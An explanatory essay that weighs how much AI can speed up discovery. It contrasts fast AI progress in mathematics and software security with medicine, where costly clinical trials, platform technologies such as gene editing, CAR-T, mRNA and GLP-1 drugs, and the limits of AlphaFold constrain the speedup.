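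These results came from two companies' models. OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence that one system can move between unlike problems, because a single unreleased model produced all of it. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, from most areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% come with a complete proof in Lean. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of the results in computer science and neighboring fields, includes a fast method for scheduling jobs on three identical machines and a proof that five colors aren't enough to color the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colors.

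Many mathematical problems remain open, including P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In a post on a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested two more as candidates for the hardest open problem that is simple to explain. One is whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. The other is the Collatz conjecture, that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.

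OpenAI's model also produced nothing worth publishing on about nine tenths of the problems it received, so anyone who wanted to solve all 100 problems on djbinder's list would still be waiting. Similarly, in the earlier model of 200 diseases, most cures arrive early but the last takes decades.

### Is the brake variety or the cost of testing?

AI made rapid progress in mathematics across thousands of distinct problems, which rules out the strongest version of the claim that variety limits the speedup. The most obvious difference from medicine is the cost of checking an answer. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an average result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost about the same, all 4,000 came to $4 million at most, though at least one of the hardest results probably took far more than the average. Testing one drug against one disease in a trial with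 780 patients, at $500,000 each, costs nearly 100 times as much.

Still, mathematics and medicine differ in many ways, and comparing them can't show which difference matters, so it helps to look at other fields where ideas are easy to test. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, looked for sudden changes in the pace of public discoveries up to August.

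METR found the sharpest acceleration in software security. Every program has its own flaws, so this field also has a great many distinct problems, and researchers can often confirm a flaw by running the program. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. AI discovered at least 18 of the 39. The increase was generally smaller for more serious flaws, and the number that attackers exploited grew much less.

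Easy testing makes rapid progress possible but doesn't guarantee it. The same review found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, which are also easy to test. One is the chess program Stockfish. A third party plays each new version 20,000 times against a fixed opponent, which is enough to detect small improvements. Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the standard chess rating scale since 2013, with no sign of a change in 2026.

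METR suggests several explanations, including that people spend more money on finding vulnerabilities and that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret. The variety of problems may be another explanation. An AI that receives 4,000 problems can solve the few hundred that suit it, whereas Stockfish's developers have a single program to improve and have already made the easy changes. If so, a field with many problems seems to progress faster when people measure progress by counting solutions.

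One of the seven series has since changed abruptly. It tracks how the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows with n. The best method known in 2024 needed about n^2.3713 operations, and the six improvements since 2010 had together lowered the exponent by 0.0024. OpenAI's October collection lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six combined. So the lack of acceleration in August was weak evidence about what AI would do by the end of the year.

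### Are mathematical problems really comparable to diseases?

Mathematical problems may be less distinct than they look, because the same methods work on many of them. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses to the October release. One mathematician, Roman Sauer, recognised a favourite trick of his in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick is to replace a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. Some of the results also depend on others. The model's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the collection.

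If methods carry over this well, the open problems in mathematics are less varied than their number suggests. That weakens the comparison, but mostly for the thinking involved rather than the testing. A mathematician who borrows a method can check whether it works on the new problem without a laboratory. Drug developers borrow ideas too, but Biogen needed two year-long trials with 1,110 patients to find out that litifilimab, which helped in skin lupus, failed in systemic lupus.

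Another objection is that AI has solved the easier problems. This was a fair description of its early successes, many of which came from the long list of problems that Paul Erdős left. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) explains that these problems have unusual features that may not extend to the rest of mathematics. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list online, had hoped that modern techniques would solve the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones. The article reports that 111 problems on the list changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier without anyone updating the list.

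The results of late 2026 are harder to dismiss in this way. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and a ranking by mentions favours problems that many people have thought about. djbinder also found no evidence that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's collection, the share was 21%.

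AI presumably solved the easier problems on the list first, so the remaining ones may take longer. But some diseases are also easier than others, and AI has not produced a similar burst of cures for the easy ones. It could hardly have done so yet, because any drug it designed in 2026 still needs years of trials.

Two other differences make progress in mathematics look faster. Developers can train AI on large numbers of mathematical problems because a computer can grade the answers, so today's models may be better at mathematics than at biology. Cheaper trials would not immediately close that gap. Mathematicians also count a problem as solved once they have a correct proof, while a drug has to help patients. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to follow once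 people understand the ideas.

Despite these differences, the cost and duration of each test seem to explain more of the gap than variety does. Variety matters in medicine largely because every new disease requires another expensive test.

### AI research

AI research lies between mathematics and medicine. Researchers have to run experiments because they often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it. But the experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to respond to treatment.

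One measure of progress is pretraining loss, which is how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen during pretraining, the first stage of building it, when it learns to predict text. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

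The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each step. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity had been falling by about 2% a year and then began to fall by about 14% a year.

This doesn't mean that AI research became seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the earlier rate was unusually low. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

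Loss also measures only part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve for Anthropic's models and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by Ivanov, estimated that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two such indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

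It's also unclear how much of the acceleration came from automated research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary causes could explain it. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With those problems fixed and spare computing power available, OpenAI could have quickly done several larger training runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation.

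nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, makes a similar argument about the capability index. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's change to AI agents that write code. But OpenAI's came before such agents were much use, so both companies may have had the same one-time gain from reasoning training.

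AI already does a lot of the work. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's figure that, by mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, but the company had more computing power too. Neither figure measures how much sooner results arrived.

Public competitions make the results of small experiments easier to compare because the hardware stays the same. In one, people try to train a small language model to a set level of loss as quickly as possible. According to METR's review, participants had credited five improvements to AI by August, which accounted for a fairly small share of the total gain. The largest AI companies may have done better in private.

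### Does computing power cap the speedup?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, includes one of the best-known forecasts of very fast AI research. It estimates how long people would need to reach each milestone without help from AI, then divides that time by the speedup expected from AI. The table gives a simplified version, using its median estimates and the speedup at the start of each stage.

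| Stage | Time without AI | Speedup | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the best coder to the best AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 | 8 months |
| From there to far better than any AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 9 months |
| From there to far better than people at all thinking | 95 years | 250 | 5 months |

About 117 years of work would take less than two years. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that speedups this large are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every part of the research. Besides designing and running experiments, researchers collect and clean data, build evaluations and test for safety. Each new subject may also need its own data and experts. If 5% of the work in the last stage still went at human speed, that stage would speed up 19 times instead of 250, and it would take five years instead of five months.

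The scenario's developers had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that an AI no faster at carrying out experiments but much better at choosing them could still more than double the rate of progress. The critic accepts that this works when progress is the product of two things, but argues that in practice AI research includes many different activities, and excellence at one can't always make up for slowness at another.

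A commenter replied with an example from pure mathematics, in which a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians all think 1,000 times as fast as a person. The commenter would expect mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times as fast, even though mathematicians also do many kinds of work. If variety of tasks doesn't impose a low limit on the speedup there, it can't be the reason to expect one in AI research, and the argument for a low limit has to depend on computing power. One of the scenario's developers also disagreed with the critic, saying that the forecast already allowed for bottlenecks.

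The critic then conceded that the argument depended mainly on a misunderstanding. In the scenario, an AI that matches the best researcher would be at least competitive with people at nearly everything researchers do, so few tasks would remain at human speed. This answers the objection about tasks, but it doesn't show that AI will become good at all of them by about the same time. Even an AI that can do every task has to wait for its experiments to run.

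*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much thinking, while computing power kept growing at its recent rate. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the time needed to run experiments as the main limit. By Amdahl's law, these guesses imply that the extra thinking would leave about half of the original time unchanged for a speedup of 2, and about 5% for a speedup of 20.

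Much of that range comes from disagreement about how much computing power better thinking could save. In small experiments, researchers spend most of their time writing the code, so AI could run many more of them. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training with human feedback, which helped later models but might not have improved GPT-2. Some researchers expected large gains from choosing experiments better, while another thought people were already good at choosing them and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could get.

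Five people can't settle the matter, especially since the interviewers found them through their own contacts and thought they represented researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews were also in March 2024, before AI agents did much research. Even so, these researchers expected far less than a 900-fold speedup in a field whose experiments all run on computers.

AI research has one advantage over medicine. When researchers find a more efficient way to train models, they can use it in their next experiments, which then need less computing power. A successful cancer drug doesn't make the next trial cheaper in the same way.

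### How much of the work fits inside a computer?

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that progress will be uneven, and fastest in fields where a computer can check the results. The table orders fields by how much of the research, from the first idea to the decisive test, can happen on a computer.

| Field | Decisive test | What has to happen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
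| Pure mathematics | Checking a proof | Nothing |
| Software security | Running the program | Very little |
| AI research | Training a model, which can take months | Building chips and data centers |
| Chemistry and materials | Making and measuring a sample | Laboratory work, some of it by robots |
| Particle physics and astronomy | Observing with a large instrument | Building the instrument and waiting for time on it |
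| Medicine | Treating patients and following them | Recruitment, treatment and waiting |

The order is approximate, and a field's position can change. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where researchers can standardise the samples, procedures and instruments, as in much of chemistry. They help less when a field depends on rare events that nobody can repeat. Good simulations would move a field up the table by ruling out many candidates before anyone tests them, but researchers need real measurements to know when to trust a simulation.

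Medicine comes last partly because researchers can share little of the testing. Physicists can use one accelerator to test many theories, while a trial usually tests one treatment in one group of patients. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that AI could increase the number of groups by designing treatments that fit patients more precisely.

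## Can one discovery solve many problems at once?

A single discovery, penicillin, worked against pneumonia, syphilis, scarlet fever and infected wounds because it killed the bacteria that caused them. Researchers can also reuse some methods, called platform technologies, against many diseases with small changes. If AI produced enough of these, the number of diseases would limit the speedup from automated research much less.

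### Amodei's argument from broad discoveries

Amodei bases much of his optimism on such discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include cheap genome sequencing, better microscopes, the gene-editing method CRISPR, mRNA vaccines, and optogenetics, in which researchers use light to make neurons fire. He thinks hundreds more remain to be found, and that powerful AI could find them at least ten times as fast as people do.

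Making broad discoveries ten times as fast would make all of biology ten times as fast only if everything else sped up as much. If broad discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast when the two halves simply add together. If each half depends on the other, as in Amdahl's law, it becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei expects the rest of biology and medicine mostly to follow from the broad discoveries, but in the past it has followed slowly.

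| Platform | Key discovery | First authorised treatment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRISPR gene editing | Programmable DNA cutting, 2012 | 2023 | 11 years |
| mRNA | Modified mRNA that provokes less inflammation, 2005 | 2020 | 15 years |
| GLP-1 drugs | The hormone raises insulin in people, 1987 | 2005 | 18 years |
| RNA interference | Silencing genes with double-stranded RNA, 1998 | 2018 | 20 years |
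| CAR-T cell therapy | T cells with an artificial receptor, 1989 | 2017 | 28 years |

The average gap is 18 years, though the starting dates are somewhat arbitrary because every discovery had forerunners. Some of that time was spent on trials, and some on technical problems such as getting mRNA into cells. Amodei notes that promising ideas also take years to gain other scientists' support, and AI might shorten that delay.

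He has several reasons for thinking that a lack of talent limits how often people make these discoveries. One is that the same people often make several, which suggests skill. Karl Deisseroth, for example, helped develop optogenetics and later a way to make brain tissue transparent. David Liu's laboratory invented base editing and prime editing, which are more precise forms of gene editing. Luck alone is a poor explanation, because if 50 discoveries fell at random among 10,000 equally good laboratories, the chance that at least one laboratory made two or more would be only about 12%. But if only 100 laboratories had the money and equipment to make such discoveries, we would expect about 12 pairs of discoveries to come from the same laboratory by chance. An early success also attracts funding and good students. So repeated success could come from skill or resources, and AI would directly supply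 only the skill.

Amodei also argues that people could have made many of these discoveries much earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he says, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The history makes this delay look less avoidable. In 1987, Japanese researchers noticed an odd repeated sequence in a bacterium's DNA but didn't know what it did. In 2005, others found that the DNA between such repeats matched DNA from viruses, and in 2007 an experiment showed that the system protects bacteria against viruses. Emmanuelle Charpentier's team discovered an essential part of the system in 2011, and the editing tool followed a year later. Even a brilliant scientist who had read all the research available in 1990 could hardly have invented the tool, because nobody had done the necessary experiments. Better thinking after the 2007 experiment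 could have saved at most five years.

Hindsight makes missed opportunities look more obvious than they were. We know which of the many odd findings of 1987 mattered, but a researcher at the time would have had to pick it out from the others. Amodei's observation that many breakthroughs began as small, unpromising projects has a similar weakness, since few people write about the small projects that failed. A fairer test would be to train a model only on papers published before 2007, ask it for the best ideas in biology, and count both the good ideas and the bad ones.

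Amodei's last reason is that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on each other, so AI could work on them at the same time. But some of his own examples do depend on earlier ones. Researchers worked out what CRISPR was for by comparing DNA sequences, so they needed sequencing first. This kind of dependence is one reason he doubts AI could make a century of progress in one year, since too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time.

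In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty agrees that broad tools are valuable. He calculates that making one common laboratory technique 10% faster could save American researchers millions of hours a year. But he thinks slow experiments and poor data hold biology back more than a shortage of computation does. Biologists can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in the bacterium *E. coli*, and inserting it to find out can take a week. He also quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse and whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had been ruining a project.

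The CRISPR example fits a weaker version of Amodei's argument. Better thinkers would probably have found some tools years sooner, but several of the delays he has in mind came partly from waiting for experiments. A tenfold increase in broad discoveries seems possible if AI also makes those experiments faster or chooses them much better.

### Gene editing for one infant

Gene editing is close to an ideal platform. Researchers can often redirect an editor from one mutation to another by changing only the guide RNA, a short molecule that leads the editor to the right place in the DNA.

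The clearest test so far involved one patient, KJ Muldoon. Soon after his birth in August 2024, doctors in Philadelphia diagnosed severe CPS1 deficiency, a disorder in which the liver fails to clear toxic ammonia from the blood. Slides by Musunuru and Ahrens-Nicklas, the doctors who led his treatment, show that he had two different mutations in the same gene. Doctors planned to keep him in hospital until he could have a liver transplant, usually at the age of one or later. Instead, the team designed a treatment to correct one of the mutations. According to NIH's *Infant with rare, incurable disease*, he received it six months after diagnosis.

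The project moved so quickly because much of the work had already been done. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) says the team had been studying customised editing since 2023. They already had a type of editor that changes single DNA letters, and fatty particles to carry its instructions into liver cells. NUCDF (2026), a patients' foundation for this family of disorders, reports that the team had developed the technology in mice with a different metabolic disease, phenylketonuria. They also drew on a long-running study of how these disorders progress, which NUCDF (2025) says helped them design the treatment and measure its success.

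They still had to find a guide RNA that worked on KJ's mutation, look for unintended edits elsewhere in his DNA, test the treatment in animals and manufacture it. Advisory Board (2025) reports that after the treatment, his doctor Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas said nobody knew how much it had helped, although his disease seemed somewhat milder. It's hard to be more precise with one patient and no control group.

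The next step is a trial that treats several disorders together. SCGE's *Study of LNP.UCD.ABE in Patients With Urea Cycle Disorders* lists seven target genes and an expected enrolment of seven patients, each of whom would receive a version of the treatment made for their mutation. Under conventional rules, each version could need its own development program, which no company would fund to treat one child.

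US regulators are changing those rules. The FDA's February 2026 draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, describes what developers should do when a disease is too rare for a normal randomised trial. They should identify the abnormality that causes the disease, target it or something closely connected to it, and confirm that the treatment reached its target. They also need to know how the disease progresses without treatment, so they can show that treated patients do better than expected. The usual legal standard for effectiveness still applies, but a small study with supporting laboratory evidence might meet it.

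A second draft, the FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), followed in October. MichBio's *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing* explains that a developer could define in advance which parts of a treatment may vary, such as the guide RNA. After the first version is approved, the developer could add others within those limits using existing clinical evidence and new laboratory tests, often without another trial. Each guide RNA would still need its own check for unintended edits. Neither draft is binding.

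Delivery limits which diseases this platform can treat. The particles go mainly to the liver, because the liver filters the blood, and NUCDF quotes a team member who hopes to reach other organs eventually. CHOP reports that the same team is now working on prime editing, which can correct more kinds of mutation, but this work is also on liver diseases. A better editor would not help a child with a brain disease without a way to get it into the brain.

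Doctors can avoid the delivery problem in blood diseases by editing cells outside the body. Casgevy, the first approved CRISPR treatment, uses the same edit for sickle cell disease and beta thalassemia, whatever the patient's exact mutation. The edit switches on a form of hemoglobin that people normally make before birth. It worked for both diseases, but the developers still ran a separate trial for each.

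### CAR-T in leukemia, lupus and solid tumors

CAR-T therapy also looks programmable. Doctors take T cells, a kind of immune cell, from a patient, add a gene for an artificial receptor, and return them to the body, where they attack cells that carry the receptor's target. Amodei notes that these cells could in principle attack anything.

So far the range has been much narrower. By the end of 2024, the FDA had approved seven CAR-T therapies, all for blood cancers, and they used only two targets. Five, including Kymriah, target a protein called CD19 on B cells, the immune cells that become cancerous in several leukemias and lymphomas. The therapy kills healthy B cells too, but people can live without them.

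Solid tumors rarely have such a convenient target, because the proteins on their cells often also appear on vital organs. In a case published in 2010, doctors treated a woman's colon cancer with T cells aimed at the protein HER2. She had trouble breathing within 15 minutes and died five days later, probably because the T cells attacked lung cells that carried small amounts of HER2. T cells also have to get into a solid tumor and survive there, and some of the cancer cells may lack the target.

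Results in solid tumors are improving but still modest. In a randomized trial in China, published in 2025, patients with advanced cancer in or near the stomach went a median of 3.3 months on CAR-T therapy before the disease worsened or they died, compared with 1.8 months on standard treatment. This is much less impressive than the result of Kymriah's leukemia trial, in which 83% of patients went into remission. In 2024 the FDA also approved a related T-cell therapy, which uses a different kind of receptor, for a rare soft-tissue cancer.

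CAR-T may carry over better from leukemia to lupus than to other cancers. In 2024, German doctors reported giving T cells aimed at CD19 to 15 patients with lupus or one of two other autoimmune conditions. All eight lupus patients went into remission, and all 15 patients stopped taking immunosuppressive drugs. The study was small and had no control group, but there is good reason to think the treatment might work in both leukemia and lupus, since both involve B cells. Diseases with different names can therefore have connections that are easy to miss, and AI that has read the literature on every disease might be good at finding them.

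### mRNA beyond COVID-19

A manufacturer can aim an mRNA vaccine at a new target by changing the mRNA sequence while keeping most of the chemistry, equipment and fatty particles. This helped companies develop COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year. Moderna later used the same approach for a successful vaccine against RSV, a virus that can endanger infants and older people.

It worked much less well against cytomegalovirus, which can cause hearing loss in children infected before birth. In October 2025, Moderna announced that its vaccine had failed in Phase 3, with an efficacy of 6% to 23% depending on how researchers defined a case. Past infection doesn't reliably prevent people from catching this virus again, which may have made an effective vaccine harder to develop. Moderna could make the vaccine quickly, but it took a large trial to show that the vaccine didn't work.

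Using the same approach against cancer is a bigger step. The COVID-19 vaccines trained healthy people's immune systems to recognize one viral protein, and everyone could get the same injection. Moderna and Merck's cancer treatment requires a different vaccine for each patient, with up to 34 targets from that person's tumor. By the time treatment starts, the tumor has already escaped the immune system once, and doctors may have to wait years to learn whether it will return.

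The first randomised trial in melanoma, a skin cancer, began in 2019, and the treatment succeeded in Phase 3 in 2026. The platform therefore took seven years for one type of cancer, compared with less than a year for COVID-19. The companies have also had to start separate trials in lung, bladder and kidney cancer. They can reuse the manufacturing process and much of what they have learned about safety, but they have to show that the treatment works in each cancer.

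### One hormone, many trials

GLP-1 drugs may be the best recent example of one discovery helping with many diseases. They imitate a gut hormone that increases insulin and reduces appetite. Companies first developed them for type 2 diabetes, and later trials found benefits in several other conditions. Tirzepatide, one of the drugs in the table, also imitates a second hormone.

| Condition | Drug | People | Duration | Result compared with placebo |
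|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | Semaglutide | 1,961 | 68 weeks | 15% weight loss instead of 2% |
| Heart disease with excess weight | Semaglutide | 17,604 | 40 months | 20% lower risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death |
| Kidney disease with diabetes | Semaglutide | 3,533 | 41 months | 24% lower risk of major kidney events or cardiovascular death |
| A common type of heart failure, with obesity | Semaglutide | 529 | 52 weeks | Fewer symptoms |
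| Narrowed leg arteries with diabetes | Semaglutide | 792 | 52 weeks | Could walk further |
| Knee arthritis with obesity | Semaglutide | 407 | 68 weeks | Less pain |
| Inflamed fatty liver | Semaglutide | 800 | 72 weeks | Inflammation resolved in 63% instead of 34% |
| Sleep apnea with obesity | Tirzepatide | 469 | 52 weeks | Far fewer interruptions to breathing |

Researchers didn't have to invent a new molecule for each row, but they did have to run a trial, because promising early evidence can be misleading. People with diabetes who took GLP-1 drugs seemed to develop dementia less often, so Novo Nordisk tested semaglutide in 3,808 people with early Alzheimer's disease. In November 2025, it announced that the drug had not slowed their decline. Another GLP-1 drug, exenatide, looked promising in a small Parkinson's disease trial but failed in a larger one with 194 patients.

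Reusing a known drug still saves a lot of time, because its developer can often go straight to a large trial. By BIO's averages, a drug takes 10.5 years to get from its first trial to approval, and skipping Phases 1 and 2 would cut that to 4.6 years, a speedup of 2.3 times. Developers can also test a drug on several conditions at once, as they did with semaglutide.

### Could treating ageing prevent many diseases?

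Many of the conditions in the table become less severe when people lose weight, which is one reason the same drug helps with so many. Some researchers propose targeting ageing, which they see as a common cause of cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other illnesses. A treatment that made people biologically eight years younger would halve their risk of dying and add about eight years to life expectancy, compared with 5.9 years for curing both cancer and heart disease.

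There is good evidence that drugs can extend life in mice. In a US government program, three laboratories independently test the same substances, including rapamycin, which doctors give to patients after organ transplants. In 2009 the program reported that rapamycin increased the age at which 90% of the mice had died, by 14% for females and 9% for males. Treatment started when the mice were 20 months old, very roughly equivalent to 60 in a person. In a later study, a higher dose extended median lifespan by about a quarter. Amodei gives a more optimistic figure, an increase of 25% to 50% in the maximum lifespan of rats.

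It is less clear that these drugs slow ageing as a whole. Most laboratory mice die of cancer, and rapamycin slows the growth of tumors, so the mice may live longer partly because the drug delays one disease. Results in primates are also mixed. Restricting food reliably extends life in many rodents, but in two long American studies of rhesus monkeys, the monkeys given less food lived longer in only one.

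A human trial that starts treatment in middle age might take decades to show an effect. Starting treatment later would shorten the wait. Suppose 3% of a group in their seventies would normally die each year and a drug reduces that risk by a fifth. Researchers need about 630 deaths to detect this, as in the survival trials described earlier, so they could follow 5,000 people for about five years. The semaglutide heart trial was more than three times as large. But a trial in older people would miss any drug that works only if people start it young.

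Funding can be an obstacle as well as the size of the trial. In 2015, scientists proposed giving the diabetes drug metformin to 3,000 older people for six years and measuring how long it took them to develop any of several diseases. The drug is cheap and off-patent, and ten years later they were still looking for most of the money to test it.

A reliable early measure of ageing would make testing much faster. Amodei suggests this may be the most important thing the field lacks, and says a drug must not be able to improve the measure without slowing ageing. The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on their DNA. They can predict who is likely to die sooner, but nobody has shown that lowering the reading makes people live longer. In a two-year trial in which healthy adults ate about 12% less, one clock showed ageing slowing by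 2% to 3%, while two others showed no significant change. AI can easily produce more clocks, but researchers need to follow people for years to learn which ones to trust.

### What AlphaFold solved

AlphaFold is a general solution to one step in research across diseases, which is finding a protein's shape. Before it, researchers had to grow crystals of the protein or photograph frozen samples with an electron microscope. Their results covered only about 17% of the amino acids that make up human proteins. In 2021, AlphaFold gave confident predictions for 58% of them.

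Transformer gives two reasons for this success besides the clean training data. DeepMind knew exactly what kind of answer it wanted, and scientists already had ways to check the predictions. In cancer research, even the form of the answer is unknown, since a cure could be a pill, an antibody or a living cell.

AlphaFold seems to have helped structural biologists without making their experiments unnecessary. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, estimated that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. This may be partly because a predicted shape makes a blurry image easier to interpret. More productive scientists may also have adopted AlphaFold sooner, which would make its effect look larger than it was.

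Studies disagree about AlphaFold's value for drug discovery. In 2023, scientists at Stanford tested how well software could predict the way drugs fit into AlphaFold's models of a large family of proteins. The predictions were no more accurate than with older kinds of model, and much less accurate than with experimental structures. But in 2024, Lyu and colleagues (*Science*) searched huge libraries of compounds for ones that bind to either of two proteins, and found good candidates about as often with AlphaFold's models as with experimental structures. Small errors in a protein's modeled shape may matter more for predicting exactly how one molecule fits than for choosing which molecules to test.

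US drug approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. It is too early to expect much change, because a drug project that began with one of AlphaFold's 2021 predictions would finish around 2034 if it spent three years in the laboratory and ten in trials. Even then, the effect may be small. If AlphaFold saved a full year of that 13-year project, the speedup would be less than 1.1-fold, and researchers already had structures for many popular targets. Transformer points out that molecular problems are the easiest for AI and the furthest from disease. For example, researchers can't learn from a protein's shape alone whether blocking it will stop a cancer from spreading.

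Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle. It does prove that AI can solve a hard, general problem in biology, but it is much weaker evidence that cures will follow quickly.

### What carries over and what doesn't

Each platform lets researchers reuse some of the work and leaves them to repeat the rest.

| Platform | What researchers can reuse | What they have to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | Editor, particles, manufacturing, some safety data | Guide RNA, checks for unintended edits, delivery to other organs |
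| CAR-T | Ways of modifying cells and managing side effects | Finding a safe target, reaching the tumor, trials |
| mRNA | Chemistry, particles, manufacturing | Choosing targets, trials |
| GLP-1 drugs | The whole drug, its dose and its safety record | A trial in each condition |
| AlphaFold | The model and its predictions | Almost everything after the protein's structure |

How much this helps depends on the fraction of the work that carries over. If a fraction s is shared, developing treatments for n diseases takes as much work as s + n × (1 − s) separate projects. Suppose researchers can share 30% of the work, including design, manufacturing and some safety testing, but have to prove the benefit separately in each disease. A hundred diseases then still take as much work as about 70 separate projects.

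The gene-editing company Beam Therapeutics expects its products to share far more of their development work. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (2026), Beam estimates that once it has one licensed editor, a version for another mutation would need about 10% of a full development package. At that rate, a hundred versions would take about as much work as 11 separate products. Beam has a financial interest in this estimate, and as of mid-November no company had yet added a version this way.

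Beam's figure is so much better because Beam assumes that clinical evidence carries over too. That is reasonable when two patients have different mutations in the same gene and the editor restores the same healthy sequence in both. Even then, MichBio notes that the FDA's draft doesn't establish that laboratory results will predict how patients do. RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to expand prior knowledge guidance* reports that companies want related guidance on reusing earlier evidence to cover other cell and gene therapies. The case for reusing evidence is weaker the more the diseases differ. For example, semaglutide succeeded in heart disease trials but the same molecule failed in Alzheimer's trials.

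## How large a speedup do forecasters expect, and where do they disagree?

Forecasts of what AI will do for medicine vary widely. At the low end, Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports survey data suggesting that the number of new development programs could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. At the high end, Amodei expects progress to become about ten times as fast, which would fit a century of progress into a decade. Both could be right, because the number of programs doesn't measure progress and Amodei's forecast begins only when powerful AI arrives. Other forecasts contradict each other even after allowing for such differences.

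### A century in a decade

In October 2024, Amodei forecast 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. By McCarty's summary, this would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but he doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year. Lockwood, a computing specialist who quotes the passage, agrees with him on both points.

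The five to ten years begin when powerful AI exists. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. If it arrived in 2027 or 2028, the period would end between 2032 and 2038.

That leaves little time for trials. Suppose approvals continue at the old rate until the first drugs invented with powerful AI finish testing. If a drug takes five years to get from invention to approval, only drugs invented in the first half of a decade can reach patients before the decade ends. To fit a century's worth of approvals into the decade, researchers would have to invent those drugs 19 times as fast as before. The table repeats the calculation for other durations.

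| Time from invention to approval | Rate of invention needed for 50 years of approvals in ten | Rate needed for 100 years of approvals in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 times the old rate | 11 times |
| 5 years | 9 times | 19 times |
| 8 years | 21 times | 46 times |
| 10 years | Impossible | Impossible |

Clinical development alone takes a median of ten years, so at today's pace a typical drug invented after powerful AI arrived would miss the deadline. Amodei's forecast for patients, unlike his forecast for laboratory discoveries, therefore depends on the very short trials that Teslo doubts are possible.

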